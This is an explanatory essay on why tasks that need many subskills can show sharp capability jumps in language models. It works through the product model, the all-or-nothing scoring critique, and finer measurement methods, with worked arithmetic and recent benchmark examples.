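# Why tasks that need many subskills can show sharp capability curves: the product model and its limits

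## The idea and the curves it is meant to explain

The product model treats the success rate on a complicated task as the product of the success rates of the abilities it requires. Suppose a task needs ten abilities, all ten have to work, and each works equally often. If each works half the time, the whole task succeeds about 0.1% of the time. The task's success rate rises to about 11% when each ability works 80% of the time, 35% at 90%, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. Someone who measured only the whole task would therefore see a gain of about eleven percentage points as the abilities improved from 50% to 80%, but about eighty points as they improved from 80% to 99%.

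This arithmetic interests AI researchers because of a puzzle about language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word. As developers make these models larger and train them longer, the average prediction error falls smoothly. Yet success on a particular task can stay near zero for a long stretch and then rise sharply. The two facts are compatible under the product model, since success on the task can jump even if every ability it requires improves gradually.

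### Terms and assumptions

A *subskill* is one ability that a task requires, with its own success rate between 0 and 1. A *composite task* counts as done only if every required subskill or step succeeds. The *product model* is the claim that a composite task's success rate P equals the product of its subskills' success rates:

P = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Here n is the number of subskills and s₁ to sₙ are their rates. When all the rates equal s, the formula becomes P = sⁿ, which gives the figures above. The rates can also differ: with nine subskills at 99% and one at 50%, P is about 46%. If any subskill is at zero, P is zero regardless of the other rates.

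Two quantities describe the shape of the curve. The *onset* is the level of resources or training at which the composite task first succeeds 10% of the time. The *10–90 window* is the range of resources or training over which success rises from 10% to 90%, and a narrower window means a steeper curve. In the ten-subskill example, success passes 10% when each subskill reaches about 79%, and 90% when each reaches about 99%. The width of the window depends on how much training the subskills need to improve from 79% to 99%, and the last few points may take little training or most of it.

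A *scaling law* is a smooth formula, usually a power law, that relates a model's error to its size, data or computing budget. *Emergence* here means a capability's apparent jump from near zero to well above zero as models grow or train longer. Other sciences use the word more broadly. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a survey that runs from physics to sociology, treats novelty as the defining feature, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. According to McKenzie, nobody has established that discontinuity is either necessary or sufficient for this kind of novelty.

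Multiplying the rates is valid only if the task meets three assumptions. First, every subskill is necessary. If a model can reach the answer by another route, a weak subskill may not lower its success rate. Second, failures are independent, so success at one subskill doesn't change the chance of success at the next. If ten subskills at 80% all failed on the same hard problems and worked on all the others, the task would succeed 80% of the time instead of 11%. Third, the model gets a single attempt, with no chance to notice and repair a mistake. A model that succeeds 35% of the time on one try succeeds at least once in two independent tries about 58% of the time. Real tasks break all three assumptions to some degree, mostly in ways that raise success above the product. The rates must also hold when the subskills are combined, since an ability that works 90% of the time alone may work less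 often when the model must use nine others alongside it.

### From BIG-bench to an explicit hypothesis

This line of thought began with an observation from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 test tasks that 450 researchers published in 2022. They tested models of very different sizes and looked at how each task's score changed with size. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author contributed to BIG-bench, reports that tasks drawing on knowledge or memorisation improved gradually and predictably, while breakthroughs at particular sizes appeared on tasks that required several steps or components, or that relied on brittle metrics. A brittle metric is a scoring rule under which a small slip can lose the whole mark. The two categories overlap, since a task with many steps often has a brittle metric too.

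The same year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' curve would not have predicted it. One example is a BIG-bench arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The scores of Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, with the sharp rise at 68 billion parameters.

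Wei and colleagues considered an explanation close to the product model. They wrote that grading a long answer by exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and they thought similar logic might apply to multi-step problems in which only the final answer earns credit. They were not satisfied with this explanation, because a jump in final answers does not explain why the intermediate steps should rise above chance, and because they also found emergence on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. They also suggested that a multi-step reasoning problem might need a network whose number of layers is at least proportional to the number of sequential steps, which would create a real threshold with no hidden gradual improvement.

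Deep Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022 that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion, as recounted by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. If a correct sum requires three correct digits, each right independently and equally often, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the accuracy on sums, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy on sums rises by 7 points and then 72, while accuracy per digit rises by 21 points for roughly a doubling in size and then 50 for a thirteenfold increase. On the logarithmic scale that such plots normally use for model size, the gains per digit do not accelerate. But the same calculation can be done on any curve, so it becomes evidence only when somebody measures the digits separately. Carrying also makes it doubtful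 that the digits are independent.

Wei and colleagues proposed a cleaner test using a synthetic task with several sub-tasks, so that researchers could see how each sub-task improves with scale and whether the combination "unlocks" emergence. A year later, in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on small image generators. They hypothesized that a composite task works like a logical AND. The model needs all the "atomic" abilities at the same time, so progress on each one multiplies rather than adds. They proposed that this "partially" drives the nonlinear growth in what large networks can do.

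Their toy calculation assumes that a model learns the atomic abilities independently and never forgets one. Here each ability is either learned or not, and a rate is the probability that training has produced the ability by a given time, whereas in the ten-ability example a rate is how often an ability works. The algebra is the same, but a single training run now goes from failure to success in one step, when the model learns the last ability. Only the average over many runs follows the smooth S-shape.

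### Two steep curves from 2025 and 2026

The models in those early studies are long obsolete. Steep rises are not.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general reasoning, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. People can solve all of them. The four leading models listed at launch in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% in the official test environment, according to The Decoder. In September its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation called the change a "step-function". In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on that setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*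 (2026).

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. Its problems can keep a specialist busy for days. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

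The product model seems to fit both tests. A FrontierMath problem requires a long argument and earns one point or none for the final answer. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test four abilities: exploring, modelling how the game works, working out the goal, and planning and carrying out the moves. An agent that explores well but never works out the goal makes no progress. The designers also wanted difficulty to come from combining ideas learned in earlier levels.

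### What the curves leave undecided

Such rises alone do not show that the product model explains them. One problem is that they are plotted against calendar time, whereas the onset and the 10–90 window are defined in terms of resources or training. The companies' successive models also differ in size, data, methods and much else, so nobody can determine either quantity from these scores.

The way models were tested also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June 2026 revision corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Some of the climb from 38% may therefore reflect these repairs, since a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong. On ARC-AGI-3, scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, and 62.7% without it. OpenAI's *How enabling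 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no change to the model itself.

An ARC-AGI-3 score also differs from a plain success rate because the scoring rule squares an agent's efficiency relative to a human baseline. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline to complete a level gets 1% for that level. If we ignore this and treat the score as a product of four equal and independent abilities, the rise from 0.5% to 70.3% means that each ability rose from about 27% to about 92%, which is itself a large improvement. Four factors sharpen a curve only modestly. The product model could turn small gains into a rise like this one only if the games required many more subskills than the four on the designers' list.

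Some ARC-AGI-3 results fit the picture of a missing factor. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% unaided and 97.1% with a harness (the software that feeds a model its observations and manages its notes) that researchers had built by hand, so the model evidently already had everything else the game required. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition system that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, and credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any one component. That result is equally compatible with contributions that multiply and contributions that add. Other evidence points away from the product model. ARC Prize saw a "binary-like pattern" in frontier models, which generally play about as efficiently as a person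 once they understand a game's mechanics. This looks more like the effect of one decisive ability than of ten mediocre ones improving together.

There are two main rival explanations. One is that all-or-nothing scoring may produce the jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of this objection, in which exact-match accuracy can jump while the underlying probabilities follow a smooth curve. The other is that the jump may come from a single ability that models learn abruptly. In support of this view, Berti and colleagues cite sharp transitions that persist even in a continuous measure of error.

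Even the steepness of a curve can be partly luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models on the same addition task, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the copies fell into two clusters, one good at the task and one bad, with few in between. Depending on which seeds were chosen, the scaling curve for the same task could jump or rise steadily. Developers of frontier models do not train dozens of copies to check whether the shape of their curve depends on the seed.

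## How the number of subskills sets the delay and the steepness

Requiring more subskills always delays success on a composite task, but it doesn't always make the rise steeper. The steepness depends on how each subskill improves and on what the plot's horizontal axis measures. Under one common assumption, raising the success rate from 10% to 90% takes the same number of doublings of model size with a hundred subskills as with one.

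### The rates that subskills must reach

If n subskills have the same success rate s, then P = sⁿ and ln P = n ln s. A small relative gain in s therefore produces a relative gain in P about n times as large. If each of ten subskills improves by 1%, P rises by about 10%, since 1.01¹⁰ is about 1.105. With a hundred subskills, the same improvement raises P by about 170%, because the gains compound.

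A gain of this kind can still be too small to see. With ten subskills, raising s from 50% to 50.5% moves P from 0.098% to 0.108%, which looks like zero on an ordinary plot. The same 1% relative improvement in s, starting from 93%, moves P from 48% to 53%.

For a task with n subskills to reach a success rate of P, each subskill needs a success rate s equal to the nth root of P. For the task to succeed half the time, s must be 2^(−1/n), which is 93.3% for ten subskills and 99.3% for a hundred.

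| Number of subskills | Rate needed for P = 10% | Rate needed for P = 50% | Rate needed for P = 90% | Reduction in each subskill's error between P = 10% and P = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 9-fold |
| 10 | 79.4% | 93.3% | 99.0% | 20-fold |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 22-fold |

A subskill's error is its failure rate, ε = 1 − s. For success on a ten-subskill task to rise from 10% to 90%, each subskill's error must fall from 20.6% to 1.05%. For the same rise on a one-subskill task, the error must fall from 90% to 10%. So a task with more subskills needs a larger proportional reduction in error, starting from a lower level.

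The required reduction settles near 22-fold because, when errors are small, P depends almost entirely on their total. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that (1 − ε)ⁿ never exceeds e^(−nε), and the two are nearly equal when ε is small. With a hundred subskills that each fail 0.7% of the time, P is 49.5% and the approximation gives 49.7%. P therefore reaches 10% when the total error nε falls to about 2.3 and 90% when it falls to about 0.105, a ratio of 21.9 whatever n is.

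*Odds Law* (2026) gives two related limits on P that hold even if failures are not independent. P is at least one minus the sum of the subskills' error rates, and at most the success rate of the weakest subskill. For example, if the error rates add up to no more than 10%, the task succeeds at least 90% of the time. With a hundred equal subskills, each can therefore have an error rate of up to 0.1%.

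The usual illustration of the product model leaves out how quickly subskills improve. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a composite task to tossing k coins that must all land heads, and plots the chance of success against the chance of heads for one coin. On that axis, the curve gets steeper as k grows. The 10–90 window, the range over which the chance of success rises from 10% to 90%, is 80 percentage points wide for one coin, about 20 for ten coins and about 2 for a hundred. But a subskill may need as much training to gain those last 2 points as to climb from 10% to 90%, and in that case the window doesn't narrow when measured in training time.

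### Subskills that follow a logistic curve

A logistic curve is the standard S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, rises fastest in the middle and flattens as it approaches 100%. Its formula is s = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds s/(1 − s). We assume that x grows steadily along the horizontal axis.

One such subskill succeeds half the time at x = 0. A task that requires ten of them succeeds half the time at x = 2.63, and a task that requires a hundred does so at x = 4.97. When the number of subskills, n, is large, this midpoint is at about ln n + 0.37, so each tenfold increase in n raises it by about 2.3 logits.

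The window narrows much less. It is 4.39 logits wide for one subskill, 3.20 for ten and 3.10 for a hundred, and it never gets below 3.08. Multiplication can therefore narrow the rise by at most 30%, and nearly all of that narrowing happens by the tenth subskill.

If the odds of success on each subskill grow in proportion to training compute, a single subskill needs 81 times as much compute to go from 10% to 90% success. A ten-subskill task needs 24 times as much, and a hundred-subskill task needs 22 times as much. To reach 50% success, the ten-subskill task needs 14 times the compute that a single subskill needs, and the hundred-subskill task needs 144 times. Adding subskills therefore causes a large delay that keeps growing, but only a modest increase in steepness that soon levels off.

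Some evidence supports logistic curves, but it comes from whole benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated, for each level of training compute, a score that only a fixed share of models exceed. An S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute fit this boundary about as well as a more flexible curve did, with the main exceptions on a test of hard mathematics problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes a similar shape for a different reason. It starts from the idea that a benchmark score rises roughly in a straight line with a model's capability until the test becomes too easy, and it uses an S-curve to smooth the corners.

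*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) fits an S-curve to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and applies the product by raising the curve to the power of the number of steps in a task. No model in its data scored above 80%, so the fitted success rate on a ten-step task can't exceed 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A ceiling like this removes the steep rise. Even if every subskill could reach 99%, a task with a hundred of them would level off at 37% and never reach the upper end of its 10–90 window.

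Two curves that fit the same subskill data can imply very different curves for a composite task, because the composite depends heavily on the last few points of each subskill's curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked scores during reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for good answers. It fitted both a straight line and an S-curve with a ceiling to the scores against the logarithm of compute, and both fitted the observed range well. If subskills followed a straight line all the way to 100%, a task that needs a hundred of them would have a window 37 times narrower than a single subskill's. If they followed logistic curves that approach 100%, the window would be only 1.4 times narrower.

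### Errors that fall as a power law

Scaling laws suggest another assumption, in which a subskill's error falls as a power of the resources used:

ε = cN^(−a)

N can stand for model size, data or compute, c sets the initial difficulty, and a sets the speed of improvement. The composite task then succeeds at the rate

P ≈ exp(−ncN^(−a))

The formula is exact if the power law describes −ln s instead of ε, and the two are nearly equal when errors are small.

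The number of subskills, n, enters this formula only through the product nc, so going from one subskill to n has the same effect as dividing N by n^(1/a). On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, this shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape, so the rise comes later but is just as steep.

With a = 0.3, doubling the number of subskills multiplies the resources needed by about 10. Ten subskills need about 2,150 times as much as one, and a hundred need about 4.6 million times as much. Going from 10% to 90% success takes a factor of 21.9^(1/0.3), or about 29,000, regardless of the number of subskills. If a single subskill works half the time at 1 million parameters, it works 10% of the time at 18,000 and 90% of the time at 530 million. A task that requires ten such subskills reaches 10% success at 39 million parameters, 50% at 2.2 billion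 and 90% at 1.1 trillion. On a plot of only models between 1 and 30 million parameters, this task would stay below 10% success and could look impossible, even though its success rate rises very gradually over the full range.

The exponent controls the steepness. The window spans a factor of about 480 if a = 0.5, and about 22 if a = 1. Demonstrations of the product model sometimes obscure this by changing several numbers at once. Slides from ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026) derive the same formula for an answer made of many tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time). To show that the curve can look almost discontinuous, they set the coefficient that contains the number of tokens to 10,000 and the exponent to 10. The exponent alone makes the rise nearly vertical, because it shrinks the window to a factor of 1.36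 for an answer of any length.

If the power law holds for the error itself, more subskills make the rise slower. With a = 0.3, a task with one subskill needs 1,500 times the resources to go from 10% to 90%, a ten-subskill task needs 20,000 times, and a hundred-subskill task needs 28,000 times. The single subskill needs the least because its error has to fall only ninefold, while each subskill's error has to fall further in the larger tasks.

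Several experiments support power laws of this general kind. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that failure rates on three robotic manipulation tasks fell as a power law in the amount of training data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that, for language models with up to 17 billion parameters, the negative logarithm of accuracy on twelve benchmarks fell as a power of training compute. Formulas fitted to the smaller runs predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of 2 percentage points.

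Krajewski and colleagues fitted these formulas only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, so their result is weak evidence about the near-zero stretch before onset. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities*, examined that stretch in much smaller models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They sampled up to 100,000 answers to each question, stopping at the first correct one, which let them measure success rates of around one in 100,000. On three tasks, these rates rose along the same kind of curve. A fit to the smaller models predicted that the largest model would have a success rate of 5.987% on a programming test, and the measured rate was 5.990%.

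None of these experiments isolates a single subskill. A benchmark score averages over many questions of different difficulty, and Krajewski and colleagues offer no mechanism for the curve they found. We also cannot count subskills from such a curve, because n and c appear only as a product. Ten subskills give the same curve as one subskill with a coefficient ten times larger.

### Errors that decay exponentially during training

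Okawa and colleagues assume much faster improvement in their toy model, where each ability has a fixed chance q of being learned at every training step. After t steps the chance that the model still lacks a given ability is (1 − q)^t, which shrinks by the same percentage at each step. The chance that it has learned all n is

P = (1 − (1 − q)^t)ⁿ

Solving for t gives the time at which P reaches a chosen level P*:

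t* = ln(1 − P*^(1/n)) / ln(1 − q), rounded up to a whole step.

If q is 0.1, the chance of having all n abilities passes 50% at step 7 when n is 1, step 26 when n is 10 and step 48 when n is 100. Each tenfold increase in n adds about 22 steps, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of n.

Whether tasks that combine more abilities have sharper learning curves depends on the axis. Okawa and colleagues write that such tasks show "much sharper learning dynamics", but when training steps are plotted on a linear axis, the rise becomes slower. The 10–90 window is about 21 steps wide for one ability, 28 for ten and 29 for a hundred. The steepest part also becomes less steep. P gains 10 percentage points in the first step with one ability, but never more than about 4 points in a step with a hundred. This happens because the model can't do the task until it has learned the last ability. Adding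 abilities makes it learn the last one later, but the timing stays just as uncertain.

The phrase is accurate on a logarithmic axis. A single ability takes about 22 times as many steps to reach 90% as to reach 10%. The ratio is 2.9 for ten abilities and 1.8 for a hundred, the latter being less than one doubling of training time. The curve for a hundred abilities also has a long flat stretch that the curve for one ability lacks. It stays below 10% for the first 35 steps and passes 90% about 30 steps later. The phrase probably describes how quick this rise is compared with the wait before it.

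The slow growth of the delay also led Okawa and colleagues to suggest that long training could bring an "explosion of capabilities", since a model that has learned many separate abilities can combine them in many ways. That conclusion relies on exponential decay. Going from ten abilities to a hundred less than doubles the training time in the toy model, but under a power law with exponent 0.3 it multiplies the required resources by about 2,150.

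### What a logarithmic axis does to the curve

Critics of emergence argue that the jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies that one of the original plots still shows a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters when redrawn on a linear axis. Wei also argues that a logarithmic axis is fair because developers increase model size by multiples, as with Google's PaLM models, which had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

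The three assumptions about subskills give different answers to the critics. The table below compares the 10–90 windows on both kinds of axis.

| How each subskill improves | Logarithmic axis: ratio of the window's end to its start with 1, 10 and 100 subskills | Linear axis: width of the window compared with one subskill, for 10 and 100 subskills |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of success grow in proportion to compute | 81, 24, 22 | 10 times, 102 times |
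| −ln s falls as a power law with exponent 0.3 | 29,000 in each case | 2,150 times, 4.6 million times |
| Error shrinks by 10% per training step | 22, 2.9, 1.8 | 1.4 times, 1.4 times |

Adding subskills does not narrow the window on a linear axis in any of these cases. It would do so if the logit grew steadily with training time, but by no more than 30%. So the critics are right about exponential decay, where the extra steepness appears only on the logarithmic axis.

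Power laws support Wei's side of the argument. With an exponent of 0.3, the start of the curve looks more abrupt on a linear axis than on a logarithmic one. If the linear axis runs from zero to the point where the task succeeds 90% of the time, the success rate passes 50% only 0.2% of the way along, so the curve rises almost vertically at the left edge and then climbs slowly towards 90%. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve is a gradual S shape spread over more than four orders of magnitude.

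### Subskills that improve at different times

These calculations all assume that the subskills are equally good at every moment, which is the condition most favorable to a sharp rise. Suppose instead that nine subskills already work 99% of the time and the tenth is still poor. The nine together multiply to 0.99⁹, or 0.91, so P is 0.91 times the tenth subskill's success rate. P reaches 10% when that rate reaches 11%, and 90% when it reaches 98.5%.

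The task's curve is therefore a slightly lowered copy of the last subskill's curve. The task improves gradually if that subskill does, and it jumps if the model learns the subskill suddenly, but multiplication adds nothing to the jump. In the image generators that Okawa and colleagues trained, for example, colour was the last missing ability for the hardest combination of attributes.

When one subskill lags behind the rest, improving the others does little. If the tenth subskill works half the time, perfecting the other nine raises P only from 46% to 50%, while perfecting the tenth raises it to 91%.

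Even moderate differences in timing remove most of the effect of n, because most subskills are almost error-free by the time the last one matters. If ten logistic subskills reach their halfway points 2 logits apart, the task reaches 50% success only 0.25 logits after the last subskill does, compared with 2.63 logits when all ten improve together. The task's window is 3.9 logits wide, which is closer to the 4.4 of a single subskill than to the 3.2 of ten simultaneous ones.

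Subskills can also improve at different speeds. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step of a task follows its own power law, the whole task never improves faster than a power law with a fixed exponent, and it slows down relative to one if the steps' exponents differ. At any moment, the task's effective exponent is the average of the steps' exponents, weighted by each step's share of −ln P. Fast-improving steps soon lose their share, so the average comes to depend mostly on the slow ones.

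For example, suppose that −ln s equals 1 for each of ten steps at some starting size, and that nine of the steps improve with an exponent of 1 and the tenth with an exponent of 0.3. The task succeeds 0.005% of the time at the starting size, then 25%, 71%, 87% and 94% of the time after successive tenfold increases in size. The first increase looks like a breakthrough, but the slow step delays the last part of the climb. The effective exponent falls from 0.93 at the start to 0.75, 0.48 and 0.35 after the first three increases.

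Hu and colleagues use this theorem to argue that multi-step reasoning is not the source of emergence, which they define as growth with a rising exponent. They observed such growth on five of eight tasks that asked small models to follow unusual patterns. They suggested that several circuits can each solve the task, and that a better one eventually takes over. This explanation fitted the curves well, although they did not look for the circuits. The theorem still allows a composite task to be abrupt if one of its steps is abrupt, because such a step doesn't follow a power law.

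Multiplying success rates thus makes the rise steeper only when many subskills approach 100% at about the same time and their remaining errors disappear quickly on the chosen axis. The rise is delayed even when neither condition holds, because the success rate on a task can't exceed that of its weakest subskill.

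## Whether the sharpness comes from all-or-nothing scoring

Exact-match scoring gives credit for an answer only if every token is right, so a long answer is a composite task even if the problem takes a single step. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) based the best-known argument against emergence on this fact. They argued that the reported jumps probably come from the researcher's choice of metric, while the models' outputs improve gradually.

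### How exact match produces a jump

Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its exact-match accuracy is then about p^L. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo compared this with edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the answer has the right length, edit distance averages about L(1 − p), which is linear in p.

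As per-token accuracy p rises from 40% to 60%, 80% and 95%, exact-match accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 1% to 8%, 33% and 77%. The average number of wrong tokens in the same outputs falls from 3 to 2, 1 and 0.25.

This is the product model with tokens in place of subskills. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo multiplied success rates to argue that nothing special happens to a model at the jump, whereas Okawa and colleagues did so to explain how networks gain new capabilities.

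Their formula assumes that −ln p falls as a power of model size, so a longer answer moves the rise in accuracy to larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. A plot that ends at the largest available model may show only the long stretch near zero and the start of the rise. Small test sets make that stretch look even flatter, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of scoring exactly zero on 100 questions.

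Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the argument by having the four GPT-3 models then available, which had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits, while edit distance on the same outputs improved gradually. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts, though they acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not really independent. Four models are few for judging whether a curve is smooth, especially since the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

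### Multiple-choice tests and image models

The same researchers then looked at which metrics produce the jumps in BIG-bench, using Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases, and 35 of the 39 metrics they examined accounted for none. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks used those two metrics.

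Multiple-choice grading can produce jumps without multiplying any probabilities. The model gets full marks if it gives the correct option the highest probability and no marks otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 45% to 55% raises the mark from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option, only improves from 0.30 to 0.20. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some tasks under multiple-choice grading, and these disappeared under the Brier score. According to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, jumps are most common under multiple-choice grading. So a large part of the 92% supports their claim about metrics but not the product model.

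They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. In one experiment, networks' accuracy at recognising handwritten digits rose gradually with network size. When the researchers gave credit only for classifying, say, ten out of ten images correctly, the same networks appeared to gain the ability suddenly. Models that classified short sequences of handwritten characters gave a similar result. In a third experiment, networks learned to reconstruct photographs, and their average error fell smoothly with size. Counting only the images whose error was below a fixed threshold produced a jump. The scoring in the first two experiments multiplies success rates by design, and the third uses a threshold, as multiple-choice grading does.

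These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps in language models. The paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### When only the complete answer is useful

In a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted the mathematics but denied that it makes all emergent abilities a mirage. He compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle increases sharply. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, also require every step to succeed. For these tasks, the steep curve correctly describes when a model becomes useful.

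Wei similarly argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any rule for giving partial credit to 37 would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the opposite intuition, that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. In practice, 376 may be good enough for a rough estimate but not for a bank balance. Edit distance doesn't measure numerical closeness. If each digit is a token, 376 and 978 are equally far from the correct answer of 378, because each has one wrong digit.

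Partial credit could still be useful for prediction. If p improves predictably, a forecaster could work out when p^L will rise, however steeply. But Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. Wei agreed that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores, but had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Barak raised the more basic difficulty that we may not know how to divide a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it.

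### Measuring success rates near zero

Hu and colleagues kept the strict metric and measured it more finely. Their repeated-sampling method, PassUntil, estimates the success rate as correct answers divided by attempts. If sampling stops at the first correct answer and that comes on attempt 500, the estimate is 0.2%. Stopping at the first success makes the estimate too high on average. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7%. The relative overestimate grows as the true rate falls, so it is largest for the smallest models.

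The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses hide the small improvements it is meant to detect.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), another version of the paper described in the previous section, reports four predictions, the best of which was the near-perfect one for a programming test. For a second series of models, the prediction was about 3% too high on the same programming test, 2% too high on questions about dates, and 19% too high on a task that asks for a film's title from a row of emojis, which researchers often cite as an example of emergence. The absolute error on the emoji task was still small, with a predicted success rate of 0.31% and a measured rate of 0.26%. But the largest model's success rate was below 7% in all four cases, so none of the predictions reached the 10% that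 marks the onset or the steep part of the curve beyond it.

### A definition of emergence based on curvature

For Hu and colleagues, emergence means growth with a rising exponent, however sudden the curve looks. To detect it, they plot the quantity

F = ln(−ln P)

against ln N, where N is the number of parameters. If P = exp(−cN^(−a)), then F = ln c − a ln N, a straight line with slope −a. This is the ordinary case, and a forecaster can extend the line to larger models. If the line flattens as N grows, progress is slower than the scaling law predicts. If it bends downwards, progress is accelerating, which is emergence as Hu and colleagues define it. On an ordinary plot of P all three can look like a sudden rise.

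The same quantity gives a short proof of their theorem about steps that each follow a power law. For a task with several such steps,

F = ln(c₁N^(−a₁) + c₂N^(−a₂) + … + cₙN^(−aₙ))

The second derivative of F with respect to ln N is the variance of the exponents, each weighted by its step's share of −ln P. A variance is never negative, so the line can't bend downwards.

The theorem contradicts Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo less than it seems. They wanted to explain why a curve looks sharp, and a product can look sharp without meeting Hu and colleagues' definition. The two papers also use the same formula for the simplest case, where all tokens have the same exponent.

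Hu and colleagues' alternative explanation, in which a better circuit eventually takes over from a worse one, does produce the downward bend. If the best circuit determines the result, F is the lowest of several straight lines at each point, so it can only bend downwards.

For example, suppose one circuit starts with −ln P at 5 and improves with an exponent of 0.1, while a second starts at 50 and improves with an exponent of 1. The model uses the first circuit at the starting size, where it succeeds 0.7% of the time, and at ten times that size, where it succeeds 1.9% of the time. It then switches to the second circuit, and success reaches 61% at a hundred times the starting size and 95% at a thousand times. Extrapolating from the first two measurements would have predicted 8% at a thousand times the starting size.

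The evidence for this explanation is thin. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* tests it on four tasks, including copying a list and reversing one, with 20 questions per task, and calls this validation "superficial". The paper fits a blend of two circuits to results from at most seven model sizes. The blend has four adjustable numbers, compared with two in the ordinary scaling law, so it would usually fit better whether or not the circuits exist.

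### Jumps that finer metrics do not remove

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't cause all the jumps, because some remain under a continuous metric. One of Wei's examples is a task in which models transcribe English into phonetic symbols. The cross-entropy loss on this task, a continuous measure of how much probability the model gives to the right answer, has a large kink at a certain model size.

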